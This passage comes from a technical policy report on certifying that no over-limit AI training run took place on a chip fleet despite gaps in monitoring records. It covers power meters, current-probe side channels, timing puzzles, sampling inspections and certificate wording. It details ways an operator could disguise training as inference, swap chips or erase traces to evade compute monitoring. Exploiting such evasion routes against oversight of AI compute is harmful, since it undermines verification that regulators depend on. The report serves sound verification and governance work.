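A building's meter is also too imprecise to check a few chips that have stopped reporting among many that are still working. At 7 megawatts, a 5% error is 0.35 megawatts, as much as 500 chips use at full speed. If 500 chips stop reporting and the other 9,500 keep working, the verifier can't learn anything reliable about the 500 by subtracting the known power from the total. A meter on each rack would be far better.

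The network taps in Cankaya's design record hashes, each of which is a commitment that fixes what the data was without revealing it. If the taps kept working during the outage and the operator has kept the data, the verifier can still check and re-run a sample of that day's work.

Suppose these checks confirm a day of users' queries that would have taken at least 90% of the chips' capacity, however efficiently the operator ran them. The remaining 10% could have done 8.6 × 10^22 operations. If the operator has lost the data, nobody can open the commitment, and it rules out much less computation. The hashes then show only that some traffic passed, and perhaps how much.

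Very light traffic would be evidence against a large run, though weaker evidence as distributed training improves. Taps between servers also miss traffic that stays inside a server, so they can't rule out a small job on eight chips.

### Recognising training from a power cable

A meter that measures power once a second misses most of the changes in a chip's supply current. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current 10 million times a second to see whether an outside observer could recognise training. A physical side channel is a physical effect of a computation, such as heat, magnetism or a change in current, that reveals something about the computation.

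They clamped a Rogowski probe, a coil that senses changes in current, around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded the probe's signal for five seconds at a time while the chip ran 17 openly available language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 25 other workloads.

The 930 ordinary recordings consist of 510 of training, 170 of inference and 250 of non-AI work, including an idle chip. As in Rahman and Tajdari's study, the classifier is a random forest. It first decides whether the chip is doing AI work, and then whether that work is training or inference. On models that weren't in its training data, it correctly classified 97% of recordings as training, inference or non-AI work. Always guessing the most common class would have been right 55% of the time.

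Much of the signal comes from a brief dip in current when the chip updates the model's parameters, a step that inference doesn't have. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed to limit this step, which would leave the arithmetic units partly idle.

They next tried to disguise training as inference in four ways and made 680 more recordings. The table shows how often the classifier still recognised training, with 95% intervals across the 17 models.

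| Disguise | Classifier trained on ordinary recordings | Classifier also trained on the other three disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the update into small pieces between inference passes | 100% | 100% |
| Throttling the training | 74–92% | 100% |
| Mixing training steps with decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Mixing decoy inference with LoRA, which trains only a small set of parameters | 30–74% | 48–88% |

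In the last disguise, the update takes up only about 1% of a recording, so it hardly changes the averages the classifier uses. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that looks for a single deep dip with mostly low-frequency content. This raised detection of the LoRA disguise to 98–100% with the better-trained classifier. They set the rule's threshold to produce no false alarms on their ordinary recordings, so the lack of false alarms there doesn't test the rule.

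The disguises also made training 28% to 69% slower than ordinary full training on the four models with reported figures. The LoRA disguise, the hardest to detect, limits which parameters the operator can change, so it is a poor way to train a large new model.

If the operator is dishonest, these results are better evidence than readings from the chip's own counters, because the operator can't change the probe's output by changing software on the server. But the probe has to be installed and protected against tampering before the gap begins, and it would probably also need inspectors on site.

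The study has limits that matter for a certificate. It covers one chip, while a large run would use thousands. The inference recordings don't include decoding, the step-by-step generation of text that produces a chatbot's replies. Every training recording contains at least one complete update, but a very large model might go longer than five seconds between updates. Continuous recording would solve that last problem, but nobody has yet shown that the classifier works on a real cluster.

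Storage looks manageable. At two bytes per measurement, the full signal takes up 1.7 terabytes per chip per day. Gargiulo and Kulp found that keeping only one measurement in 256 still gave about 95% accuracy, which would cut storage to 6.6 gigabytes per chip per day. The verifier could also keep short recordings from random moments.

The probe doesn't respond to steady current, so it can't measure how much energy a chip used. It could show that 10,000 chips were doing inference but not how heavily they were being used. A power meter would measure that, and the two instruments together would rule out much more than either could alone.

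### Timing and memory tests

The verifier can also test a chip by giving it work. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) send a GPU puzzles and time the answers. A chip that is busy with something else should return its answers late.

They tried three kinds of puzzle. The first makes the chip search through many possible answers in parallel, as in cryptocurrency mining. The second makes it work through steps in order, and the third makes it multiply large matrices, the main operation in AI work. In one experiment, they timed the search puzzle on a T4, an older Nvidia card, with nothing else running, with a small language model running, and with a larger one running. The larger model delayed the answers most. Search times vary a lot by luck, so the verifier needs many answers before it can conclude anything. The puzzle with ordered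 steps gave much steadier times.

A fourth test checks what is in the chip's memory. The verifier fills part of the memory with random data and later sends a nonce, at a moment that the operator can't predict. The chip has to combine the nonce with the stored data and reply. If the operator has moved the data out to make room for another job, the chip has to fetch it over a slower link, and the delay is roughly

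*extra time = size of the data ÷ speed of the link*

Suppose a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory is required to hold 60 gigabytes of the verifier's data. If the data were stored elsewhere, fetching it all over a link that carries 60 gigabytes a second would delay the chip's reply by about a second. A prompt reply is therefore good evidence that no other job was using more than 20 gigabytes of the chip's memory at that moment. This could work well for chips that the operator has declared idle, but chips that are serving users need the memory for that work.

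None of these tests distinguishes training from inference, and Monfared and colleagues offer them as heuristic indicators, not proofs. A further weakness for a no-run certificate is that the method can identify a GPU's model but not the individual GPU. Monfared and colleagues accept that an operator may use an identical chip to solve a puzzle meant for another. An operator with 10,000 identical chips could set some aside to solve puzzles while using the rest for training. To prevent this, the verifier would have to test all the chips at the same moment, so that none could be substituted for another.

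These answers also have to be collected live. A verifier that starts sending puzzles on Wednesday learns nothing about Tuesday.

### Logs that survive on the chip

Stored readings that arrive late can fill a gap if their hash chain is complete, and an unbroken energy total can lower the ceiling on how much computation an almost idle chip could have done during the gap. Both kinds of evidence require the chip to protect the record from its operator. Monfared and colleagues warn that someone with full control of the server can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current GPUs, and that even the H100 has no built-in sealed log.

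An ordinary log from the chip or server is still useful to an investigator. It may show that a driver crashed at 14:02, just before the readings stopped. If it contains traces of an undeclared job, it can prove a violation, since an operator would hardly forge evidence against itself. But a log with no such traces doesn't rule out a run, because the operator could have removed them. The IAEA applies a strict rule in a similar case, where inspectors can't use a monitoring device's data to draw independent conclusions if someone has compromised a security-critical part of the device.

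### Inspecting sixty random chips

Traces of a run may also remain on the machines themselves, for example as copies of the model on a server's disk or as the snapshots that Shavit wants each chip to save. The verifier doesn't have to inspect every chip to have a good chance of finding one. If a run used a fraction f of the chips, and each of those chips still has a readable trace, then inspecting n chips at random finds at least one trace with probability

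*P = 1 − (1 − f)^n*

With f = 5% and n = 60, the chance that all 60 sampled chips are clean is 0.95^60, or 4.6%, so the verifier has about a 95% chance of finding a trace. The size of the cluster hardly matters, since a sample of 60 chips works about as well for a cluster of 100,000 as for one of 10,000.

The verifier can work out f from the size of the run it wants to exclude. The IAEA does this for nuclear material with the formula

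*n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))*

where N is the number of items, β is the acceptable chance of missing a diversion, and D is the smallest number of items that would have to be short for the missing material to add up to the amount of concern. For chips, D is the smallest number that could do the forbidden run in the time available.

Suppose the verifier wants to rule out a training run of 10^23 operations on the missing day. One chip can do at most 8.64 × 10^19 operations in a day, so the run needs at least 1,158 of the 10,000 chips. The formula gives 26 inspections for a 5% chance of failing to detect the run. If the operator had twelve days without records, it could complete the same run on only 97 chips, and the verifier would need 305 inspections.

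The verifier has to choose the chips at random. A training run would normally use all eight chips in a server, so inspecting more than one chip per server adds little. Inspecting all 64 chips in eight random servers therefore gives only a 34% chance of finding a run that used 5% of the servers. The verifier should instead choose chips from about 60 different servers. The operator should also have to leave the disks untouched until the inspection. Nuclear inspectors similarly isolate, or "freeze", unverified material until they can measure it.

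The IAEA formula assumes that inspectors recognise a short item whenever they pick one. For chips, this means that the trace is still there. If only one in five of the chips used for the run has a readable trace, the chance of success for 60 inspections falls from 95% to 45%:

*1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.2)^60 = 45%*

If the fault that stopped the readings also erased the traces, a later inspection has no chance of finding them. Suppose a faulty update stopped the collector on all 10,000 chips and wiped every server's local disk. The verifier would then learn nothing from inspecting 60 chips and finding them clean, or even from inspecting all 10,000. But someone who reads "60 inspected, none suspicious" in a report might take it for 95% confidence.

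A sensible precaution is to look for traces of permitted work from the same hours. If the operator says the chips were answering queries, the 60 servers should contain records of those queries. If they don't, the disks have probably lost other traces too. Finding the records rules out a complete wipe, but the operator could still have deleted only the evidence of training.

### When two records fail together

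A common-cause failure is a single fault that affects two or more systems at once. It is the main reason a second record may be weaker evidence than it seems.

Suppose a collector and a power meter are each down for 1% of a ninety-day window. If their failures are independent, both will be down for about 0.01% of the time, or 13 minutes. But if a tenth of each one's downtime comes from a shared power supply, both will be down for at least 0.1% of the time, or 130 minutes. On 100,000 chips, that raises the expected ceiling from 7.8 × 10^22 operations to at least 7.8 × 10^23. The shared supply is especially bad if it serves only the monitoring equipment, because the chips keep running when it fails.

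Even when neither record is missing, their agreement is not independent evidence if the two devices share a clock or a signing key. If both devices take their time from a server that is ten minutes fast, their records will agree and both be wrong. A shared signing key is worse, because someone who steals it can forge both records and make them match.

A verifier can look for shared parts by listing what each record depends on. The table shows an invented site.

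| Record | Power | Clock | Signing key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip readings | Server | Operator's time server | Each chip's own |
| Rack power meter | Monitoring circuit | Operator's time server | Site key |
| Network tap | Monitoring circuit | Verifier's | Site key |
| Current probe | Verifier's battery | Verifier's | Verifier's |

Some of the site's four records (the chip readings, the meter, the tap and the probe) can fail together. One failed circuit stops both the meter and the tap, and one stolen key makes both untrustworthy, so they count as one record for those two faults. If the operator's time server is wrong, the chip readings and the meter show the same wrong time. The probe is the best check on the rest because it shares only a clock with the tap and nothing with the other two.

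The list should also include software, network connections and people. Two devices with separate power, clocks and keys still share an important weakness if the same technician can open both.

### Closed, narrowed or left open

Later evidence closes a gap if it accounts for the chip-time as well as an intact record would have. It narrows the gap if it lowers the ceiling on unaccounted-for chip-time, but not to zero. If the ceiling stays the same, the gap remains open, even if the operator's explanation has become more believable.

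The table applies these definitions to the missing day on 10,000 chips. Each row is a separate case.

| Evidence | Operations still in doubt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every stored reading arrives late and passes its checks | None | Closed |
| A trusted meter shows no power, and seals show that nobody moved the chips | None | Closed |
| A trusted meter shows 1.2 megawatts all day | 2.9 × 10^22 | Narrowed |
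| Probes show inference all day on 9,500 chips | 4.3 × 10^22, plus an allowance for detector errors | Narrowed |
| Re-runs confirm queries that needed 90% of capacity | 8.6 × 10^22 | Narrowed |
| Sixty random chips are clean, and traces would have survived | 4.3 × 10^22, with 95% confidence | Narrowed |
| Sixty random chips are clean, but the fault may have erased traces | 8.6 × 10^23 | Open |
| The operator's unsigned logs show only inference | 8.6 × 10^23 | Open |

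The sampling result is weaker than the others because sampling has a 5% chance of missing a run on 500 chips. A verifier that reports it should give the confidence level next to the number.

If two trustworthy records narrow the same gap, the verifier can use the lower ceiling but can't multiply the two reductions. Suppose probes leave 5% of the capacity in doubt and the re-runs leave 10%. The safe figure is 5%, or 4.3 × 10^22 operations. Multiplying would give 0.5%, which is too low if the 500 chips without probes are all among those that the queries didn't need. To go below 5%, the verifier would need evidence about those 500 chips.

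## What can still be certified after a failure

Late records, power meters and inspections will close some gaps and narrow others, but some chip-time will usually remain unaccounted for. The verifier then has to decide what it can still certify.

No standard covers that decision. The four outcomes described here are a proposal that combines the arithmetic of the capacity ceiling with ideas from other fields, and nobody has adopted it.

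### Four possible outcomes

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes secure hardware that would issue receipts for a chip's work. An operator could use these receipts to prove that its permitted workloads add up to the data centre's total capacity. After a monitoring failure, some of that capacity is unaccounted for, and the verifier has to work out whether it would be enough for a forbidden training run.

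Let U be the capacity ceiling for all remaining gaps, D the declared training that hidden work could have extended, and F the limit.

| Outcome | Test |
|---|---|
| Unqualified certificate | D + U is no more than F |
| Certificate with exclusions | D + U is no more than F once the verifier leaves out certain named chips and hours, and those are a small part of the whole |
| Certificate for a larger run size | D + U is no more than some larger size, and that size is well below what the chips could do in the whole window |
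| Refusal | No useful claim passes any of these tests |

An unqualified certificate doesn't require a perfect record, only gaps that are too small in total to take any run past F.

When a monitoring failure is confined to one place, the verifier can exclude the affected chips from the certificate. Suppose one building holds 1,500 of an operator's 20,000 chips and has had no trustworthy records for ninety days. Those chips could have performed 1.17 × 10^25 operations in that time, so the verifier can't issue an unqualified certificate that no training run reached 10^25. It can still certify the other 18,500 chips and name the excluded building, so that readers know where a forbidden run could have taken place and can ask about it.

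The test for exclusions needs a cap on how much can be excluded, because a verifier could otherwise pass any operator by excluding every gap. The two sides would have to agree on the cap in advance. Ten percent of all chip-time seems a generous maximum, and the building above accounts for 7.5%.

When the gaps are scattered over many chips, it makes sense to certify only that no run exceeded a larger size, but that size also needs a cap. At full speed, 20,000 chips that each peak at 10^15 operations per second can perform 1.56 × 10^26 operations in ninety days, so a certificate that they did no run above 2 × 10^26 operations in that time would be true even without monitoring.

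Refusing to issue a certificate means that the verifier can't support a useful claim. If the records show a training run over the limit, the verifier should report a violation instead.

### A window with four failures

Suppose an operator has those 20,000 chips, a ninety-day window and a limit of 10^25 operations. The intact records show no training, so D is zero. Four failures happened at different times, and no later evidence has narrowed them.

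| Failure | Chips | Duration | Chip-hours | Capacity ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation lapse | 4,000 | 72 hours | 288,000 | 1.04 × 10^24 |
| Collector outage | 20,000 | 6 hours | 120,000 | 4.3 × 10^23 |
| Records that nobody can date | 20,000 | 30 minutes | 10,000 | 3.6 × 10^22 |
| Counter resets | 500 | 24 hours | 12,000 | 4.3 × 10^22 |
| Total | | | 430,000 | 1.55 × 10^24 |

The total is about 15% of the limit, so the verifier can issue an unqualified certificate at 10^25 operations. It could do so even if the operator had declared a training run of up to about 8.45 × 10^24 operations.

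If failures overlap, the verifier must count the shared chip-time only once. Suppose the six-hour outage happened during the 72-hour lapse. The 4,000 chips in the lapse are then counted in both rows for those six hours, which overstates the total by 24,000 chip-hours. The correct total is 1.46 × 10^24 operations. The safest method is to make one timeline per chip, mark every minute that lacks a trustworthy record for whatever reason, and add up the marked minutes.

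At a limit of 10^24, like the one in the treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed, the verifier can't issue an unqualified certificate without more evidence. Even if the four failures overlapped as much as possible, the total would be 1.38 × 10^24. If the verifier later recovered good records for 39 of the 72 hours of the attestation lapse, the total would fall just below 10^24.

Without that evidence, the verifier can qualify the certificate in two ways. It can exclude the 4,000 chips for the 72 hours of the lapse, which is only 0.7% of all chip-time. The other three failures add up to 5.1 × 10^23, so it can certify the rest at the limit of 10^24. But the excluded chips could have completed a run of 1.04 × 10^24 in that time, slightly more than the limit. Or it can certify every chip for the whole window at 1.6 × 10^24.

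The larger run size seems more useful, since it leaves nothing out and the increase is modest. Shavit argues that missing a violation of less than twice the limit may have limited consequences, because a model's performance improves slowly as its training compute grows. A government that treats 10^24 as a firm line might still prefer the exclusion, and the certificate could make both statements.

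### A month without attestation

If the attestation lapse affects all 20,000 chips for 30 days, its ceiling alone is 5.2 × 10^25 operations. This is more than five times the limit of 10^25, so an unqualified certificate cannot be issued.

Excluding the month would exempt every chip for a third of the window. That is enough for five forbidden runs, far above any sensible cap, so the exclusion shouldn't be accepted even though the other 60 days pass easily.

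The arithmetic would also support a certificate that no training run reached 10^26 operations. But the chips would have to average 64% of their peak speed for ninety days without a break to reach that total, and training usually achieves no more than 60%. The certificate would therefore mostly rule out something the operator probably couldn't have done anyway.

The verifier should therefore refuse to certify the claim at 10^25. With the other three failures unchanged, it could have certified the claim if monitoring had lapsed on all the chips for no more than about five and a half days. For the claim to be certified after a 30-day lapse, the operator would need to produce evidence covering the other 24 and a half days.

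### Emissions rules and missing hours

US power plants that monitor their emissions continuously also have hours with no valid reading. Part 75 of the federal environmental regulations requires the owner to enter substitute values for those hours, which become less favorable to the owner as the monitor becomes less reliable. The steps are in *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations.

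In an invented example, a sulphur dioxide monitor reads 210 parts per million just before a 30-hour gap in its data and 230 just after it. Over the previous 720 valid hours, 90% of readings were no higher than 300, 95% were no higher than 330, and the highest was 400. The plant could never emit more than 2,000. Availability is the share of time for which the monitor has valid data.

| Monitor availability | Value for each missing hour |
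|---|---|
| 95% or more | 300 |
| 90% to 95% | 330 |
| 80% to 90% | 400 |
| Below 80% | 2,000 |

An owner with at least 95% availability can fill a gap of up to 24 hours with 220, the average of the readings on either side. For oxygen, where a low reading is the unfavourable one, the rule uses low percentiles and minimums instead.

Two exceptions would carry over well to AI chips. According to eCFR, an owner doesn't need a substitute value if a certified backup monitor recorded the missing hours. A plant with pollution controls may use a lower substitute value if it can show that the controls worked properly during the gap. In both cases, independent evidence reduces the assumed emissions, as it would reduce a capacity ceiling for AI chips.

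The substitute values would make a no-run certificate unreliable. The equivalent quantity for a chip is training operations per hour. If the chips only answered queries in the previous 720 hours, the average, both percentiles and the recorded maximum are all zero. An operator with 80% monitoring availability could then have its gaps counted as zero training. Over ninety days, 20,000 chips could perform 3.1 × 10^25 operations during those gaps, enough for three forbidden runs.

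Only the harshest step, the maximum potential value, corresponds to the capacity ceiling. The milder steps make sense for a chimney because a boiler that burns the same fuel probably emits about as much in a missing hour as in the hours around it. They make less sense for a chip, which can switch from inference to training in the minute after the collector stops.

Escalation is still worth borrowing because it gives the operator a reason to maintain its monitors. Poor monitor availability could lead to more frequent inspections in the next window, or a smaller fault allowance. It shouldn't affect the ceiling, which has to be the maximum from the first missing minute.

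### How the test-ban network states its limits

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of stations that monitor for nuclear explosions. CTBTO's *Fifth workshop on ims operation and maintenance, 3 to 9 october 2015* (2015) gives the treaty's requirements for data availability, which are 95% to 98% for the stations, depending on their type, and 99.5% for the communications system that links them to headquarters. It also describes difficulties, including lightning, harsh weather and sites far from a reliable power supply.

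A 98% requirement allows about 43 missing hours in ninety days. That is demanding for a station in Antarctica, but a fixed percentage would be a poor standard for AI chips, because a certificate allows a much smaller percentage loss on a large fleet than on a small one. A 2% loss still allows a certificate at 10^25 for 20,000 chips, but not for 100,000.

The network's handling of outages offers a better lesson. CTBTO's *Threshold Monitoring at SnT2025* (2025) describes software that estimates, every ten seconds, how large an event must be for at least three of the main seismic stations to detect it with 90% confidence. That size rises when a station fails, a communications link breaks or a big earthquake masks smaller signals. The CTBTO can therefore still make a claim about the period of an outage, but only for larger explosions. Similarly, a no-run certificate could still cover a period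 of failed monitoring, but only for larger training runs.

An older calculation is even closer to the capacity ceiling. Ringdal and Kvaerna (1989) started from the noise that seismic stations had actually recorded and worked out how large an event could have hidden beneath it. For an event of magnitude m, they calculated

*g(m) = 1 − f(m)*

where f(m) is the chance that its signals would have stayed below the recorded noise at every station. Their limit is the magnitude at which g(m) reaches 0.90.

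Suppose three stations had chances of 50%, 50% and 60% of recording a magnitude 3.0 event above their noise. If the stations are independent, the chance that all three miss it, f, is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.1. The chance that at least one records it, g, is therefore 0.9, and the limit is 3.0. If the third station is down, f rises to 0.25 and g falls to 0.75, so the limit rises to the magnitude at which the two remaining stations have a combined chance of 90%.

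Ringdal and Kvaerna warn against reading this limit as a detection threshold, since detecting an event requires a signal that stands out clearly from the noise. Like the capacity ceiling, the limit describes only what the record could have missed.

A large explosion shakes the ground at many seismic stations, so the others can partly make up for one that fails. But if a chip stops reporting, its neighbours' readings normally contain nothing about what it did.

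Kvaerna (1992) shows how to choose a size that the records can support. Whenever the limit rose above magnitude 2.6, Kvaerna could trace the rise to signals from an identified event. In several intervals the limit reached between 2.5 and 2.6 with no such explanation, and all of these intervals coincided with heavy background noise at one seismic station or gaps in its recordings. Kvaerna settled on 2.6. A no-run verifier could likewise prefer a slightly weaker claim with no unexplained exceptions.

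### What auditors do when evidence is missing

Auditors have the most developed rules for signing a statement on incomplete evidence. *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, requires auditors to judge whether the possible errors are material, meaning large enough to matter to a reader, and whether they are pervasive.

Errors in accounts are pervasive if they aren't confined to specific items, if they are confined but could represent a substantial proportion of the whole, or if they concern disclosures that readers need to understand the accounts. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), the latest Irish version, keeps this definition.

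| What the auditor finds | Audit opinion | Closest no-run outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Enough evidence, no material errors | Unmodified | Unqualified certificate |
| Missing evidence, possible errors material but not pervasive | Qualified | Exclusions or a larger run size |
| Missing evidence, possible errors material and pervasive | Disclaimer | Refusal |
| Good evidence of material and pervasive errors | Adverse | Finding of a violation |

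The test for missing evidence depends on what undetected errors, "if any", could amount to, so an auditor can apply it without believing that there are any. The capacity ceiling uses the same reasoning. The pervasiveness test also gives sensible results in the two worked cases. A 72-hour lapse on 4,000 chips isn't pervasive, because it affects only specific chips and 0.7% of the chip-time, whereas a 30-day lapse on all the chips is pervasive by any reading.

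Several of the standard's detailed rules would suit a no-run scheme. If an auditor can't carry out a check but gets the same evidence another way, the standard doesn't count this as a limitation. Likewise, a monitoring gap shouldn't count if later evidence has closed it. In extremely rare cases, an auditor must disclaim an opinion because several uncertainties might combine, even though there is enough evidence about each one. A no-run verifier would normally be in this position, because small gaps add up.

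If a company's managers restrict an audit, the auditor asks them to lift the restriction, then raises it with the people who oversee them and looks for other ways to get the evidence. If this fails and the possible errors are pervasive, the auditor withdraws or, if that isn't possible, disclaims an opinion. An operator that refuses to hand over stored records should expect similar treatment.

An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole can't declare one part sound in the same report, because the two statements would contradict each other. By analogy, a verifier that refuses a certificate because of the 30-day lapse shouldn't add that the other 60 days were clean. It could issue a separate certificate for a shorter window, with the dates in its title so nobody mistakes it for one covering all 90 days.

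The main difference is that auditors use professional judgement to decide what is material or pervasive. A no-run scheme can replace most of that judgement with a calculation, though the caps on exclusions and on larger run sizes would still have to be negotiated.

### Can a very large fleet pass?

One objection to worst-case ceilings is that they could make certification impossible for the operators that matter most. A million chips at full speed could reach 10^25 operations in 2.8 hours, or 10^24 in 17 minutes, so an outage that long in a shared collector would rule out an unqualified certificate at the corresponding limit. Inspections also become more expensive as the stockpile grows. Shavit calculates that, for a given size of run, the number of chips to inspect is a roughly fixed fraction of the stockpile, although he thought in 2023 that an agency about the size of the IAEA could monitor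 runs of 10^25 operations or more.

The objection's arithmetic is correct, but the difficulty comes from the fleet's speed, not from the ceiling. It is harder to certify that no forbidden run took place on a fleet that could finish one in an afternoon than on a fleet that would need a week. A more lenient formula would produce more certificates, but the evidence for them would be no stronger.

One milder formula assumes that the chips ran at a realistic speed. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that cloud providers could estimate each customer's compute from billed chip-hours and a default utilization. At 40% utilization, the four failures in the first worked case could hide at most 6.2 × 10^23 operations, which is below the claim's threshold of 10^24. A certificate based on this formula would have to state the utilization it assumes, because at 65% the total would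 exceed 10^24.

Better monitoring is a more satisfying answer, and an operator with a million chips can afford separate collectors for each building, local storage and independent sensors. Kimpson describes a check on supply current that is trained only on permitted work. It still detected at least 99.9% of the recordings in every group of disguised training. The tests were small, though, and a large fleet would need sensors like this on a very large number of chips.

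Limiting the connections between chips could help even more. The reason to add all the gaps together is that one run could use them all. If the chips sit in Scher and Thiergart's pods of 128, with links to the outside that are too slow for shared training, the verifier can compare each pod's gaps with the limit separately, and the size of the fleet would hardly matter. At 10^15 operations per second per chip, a pod that nobody monitored for the whole ninety days could perform 9.95 × 10^23 operations, just under 10^24.

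This result does not hold for newer chips. At the 4-bit speed of Nvidia's Rubin chips, one pod could perform 3.5 × 10^25 operations in the same time, so its own records would matter again. The verifier would also have to guard the cables. Ordinary small sites cannot replace pods, because distributed training could combine the sites.

The limit may also move. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. That would mean raising the threshold as training runs grow, and a higher threshold would leave more room for gaps in monitoring. Scher and Thiergart expect better algorithms to make dangerous training possible with less compute, so a treaty meant to prevent it might have to lower its limit. For a fleet of a million fast chips under a limit of 10^24, most certificates would probably be refused unless the fleet had pods or near-perfect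 records.

### Why one confidence score is not enough

A minister or company board may find four outcomes and a list of gaps too complicated and ask for a single score, but a high score could easily hide the one gap that matters.

A verifier might score each part of the monitoring by the share of chip-time it covered. Given the month without attestation and the other three failures, attestation would score 66.7%, the collector 99.7%, the clocks 99.98% and the counters 99.97%. The average of 91.6% is misleadingly high, because the operator could have completed five forbidden runs during the window.

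Changing the weights wouldn't solve the problem. Any average lets good performance in one part offset bad performance in another, but working clocks are no evidence about chips that ran unknown software. A score also leaves out the size of the fleet, which determines how much computation the missing share could amount to.

The test-ban network has dealt with a similar problem by publishing more than one figure. *Global Seismic Threshold Monitoring* (Taylor and Kvaerna, 1999) describes a website with hourly maps of the average and worst-case detection thresholds around the world, alongside plots of when each station was working. For the hour from 08:00 on 4 March 1999, the maps show a severe loss of sensitivity after a magnitude 5.8 event in the Celebes Sea, and the plots show that several stations were also down. An average over the whole day would have hidden much of this.

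If readers want a single number, the best choice is D + U, the smallest run size that the records can rule out. It is 1.55 × 10^24 in the first worked case and 5.2 × 10^25 in the second. It is in the same units as the limit, and every extra gap raises it. It is valid only if the training detector works and the signing keys are safe, so the certificate has to cover those two conditions separately.

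### What the certificate has to disclose

For the first worked case, the main statement could be quite short:

*No training run performed more than 10^25 operations on the 20,000 listed chips between 00:00 UTC on 1 July and 00:00 UTC on 29 September. Trustworthy records are missing for 430,000 chip-hours, in which the chips could have performed at most 1.55 × 10^24 operations. The remaining records show no training.*

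If the certificate has exclusions or applies to a larger run size, that must appear in the title and the opening sentence, because most readers would miss a qualification on page 40. The audit standard requires a heading such as "Qualified Opinion" and the words "except for the possible effects of" the problem.

The certificate should list the chips by serial number, with their peak speed and the number format to which that speed applies. Each gap should have its own entry giving the chips affected, the start and end times, the kind of failure and the gap's share of the ceiling. Auditors have to explain why they couldn't obtain evidence, and a verifier should do the same, writing "unexplained" when the reason is unknown. If other evidence narrowed a gap, the entry should name that evidence and give any associated confidence level.

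Declared training must also appear, because it uses up part of the limit. So must the detector's error rates and any assumption that lowered the ceiling, such as a utilization below 100%. eCFR's *Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures* requires emissions systems to automatically record the availability of each measurement. Similar figures for attestation, collectors, clocks and counters would help readers compare one window with the next, provided nobody averages them.

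It is just as important for the certificate to state plainly that it covers only work done on the listed chips during the window, not the compute that went into an existing model. Shavit points out that several operators could each contribute a small share of their chips to one forbidden run, so the text should also warn readers not to combine two certificates without recalculating the total gaps and declared training.

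The certificate should include its date of issue and the discoveries that would cancel it, such as the theft of signing keys during the window. Taylor and Kvaerna's maps went online before analysts had finished checking the list of seismic events, so at first they showed no events. A verifier might similarly publish a provisional certificate while late records are still arriving, if it clearly labels the certificate as provisional and replaces it by a fixed date.

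A refusal to certify needs almost as much detail. Auditors who disclaim an opinion must still describe any other problems they know of that would have affected it, and a verifier that refuses a certificate should likewise publish its list of gaps. Operators may fairly object that the list shows attackers where the monitoring is weak, so the serial numbers and exact times could go only to the parties to the agreement. The public version would still need the number of chips, the length of each gap and the total ceiling.
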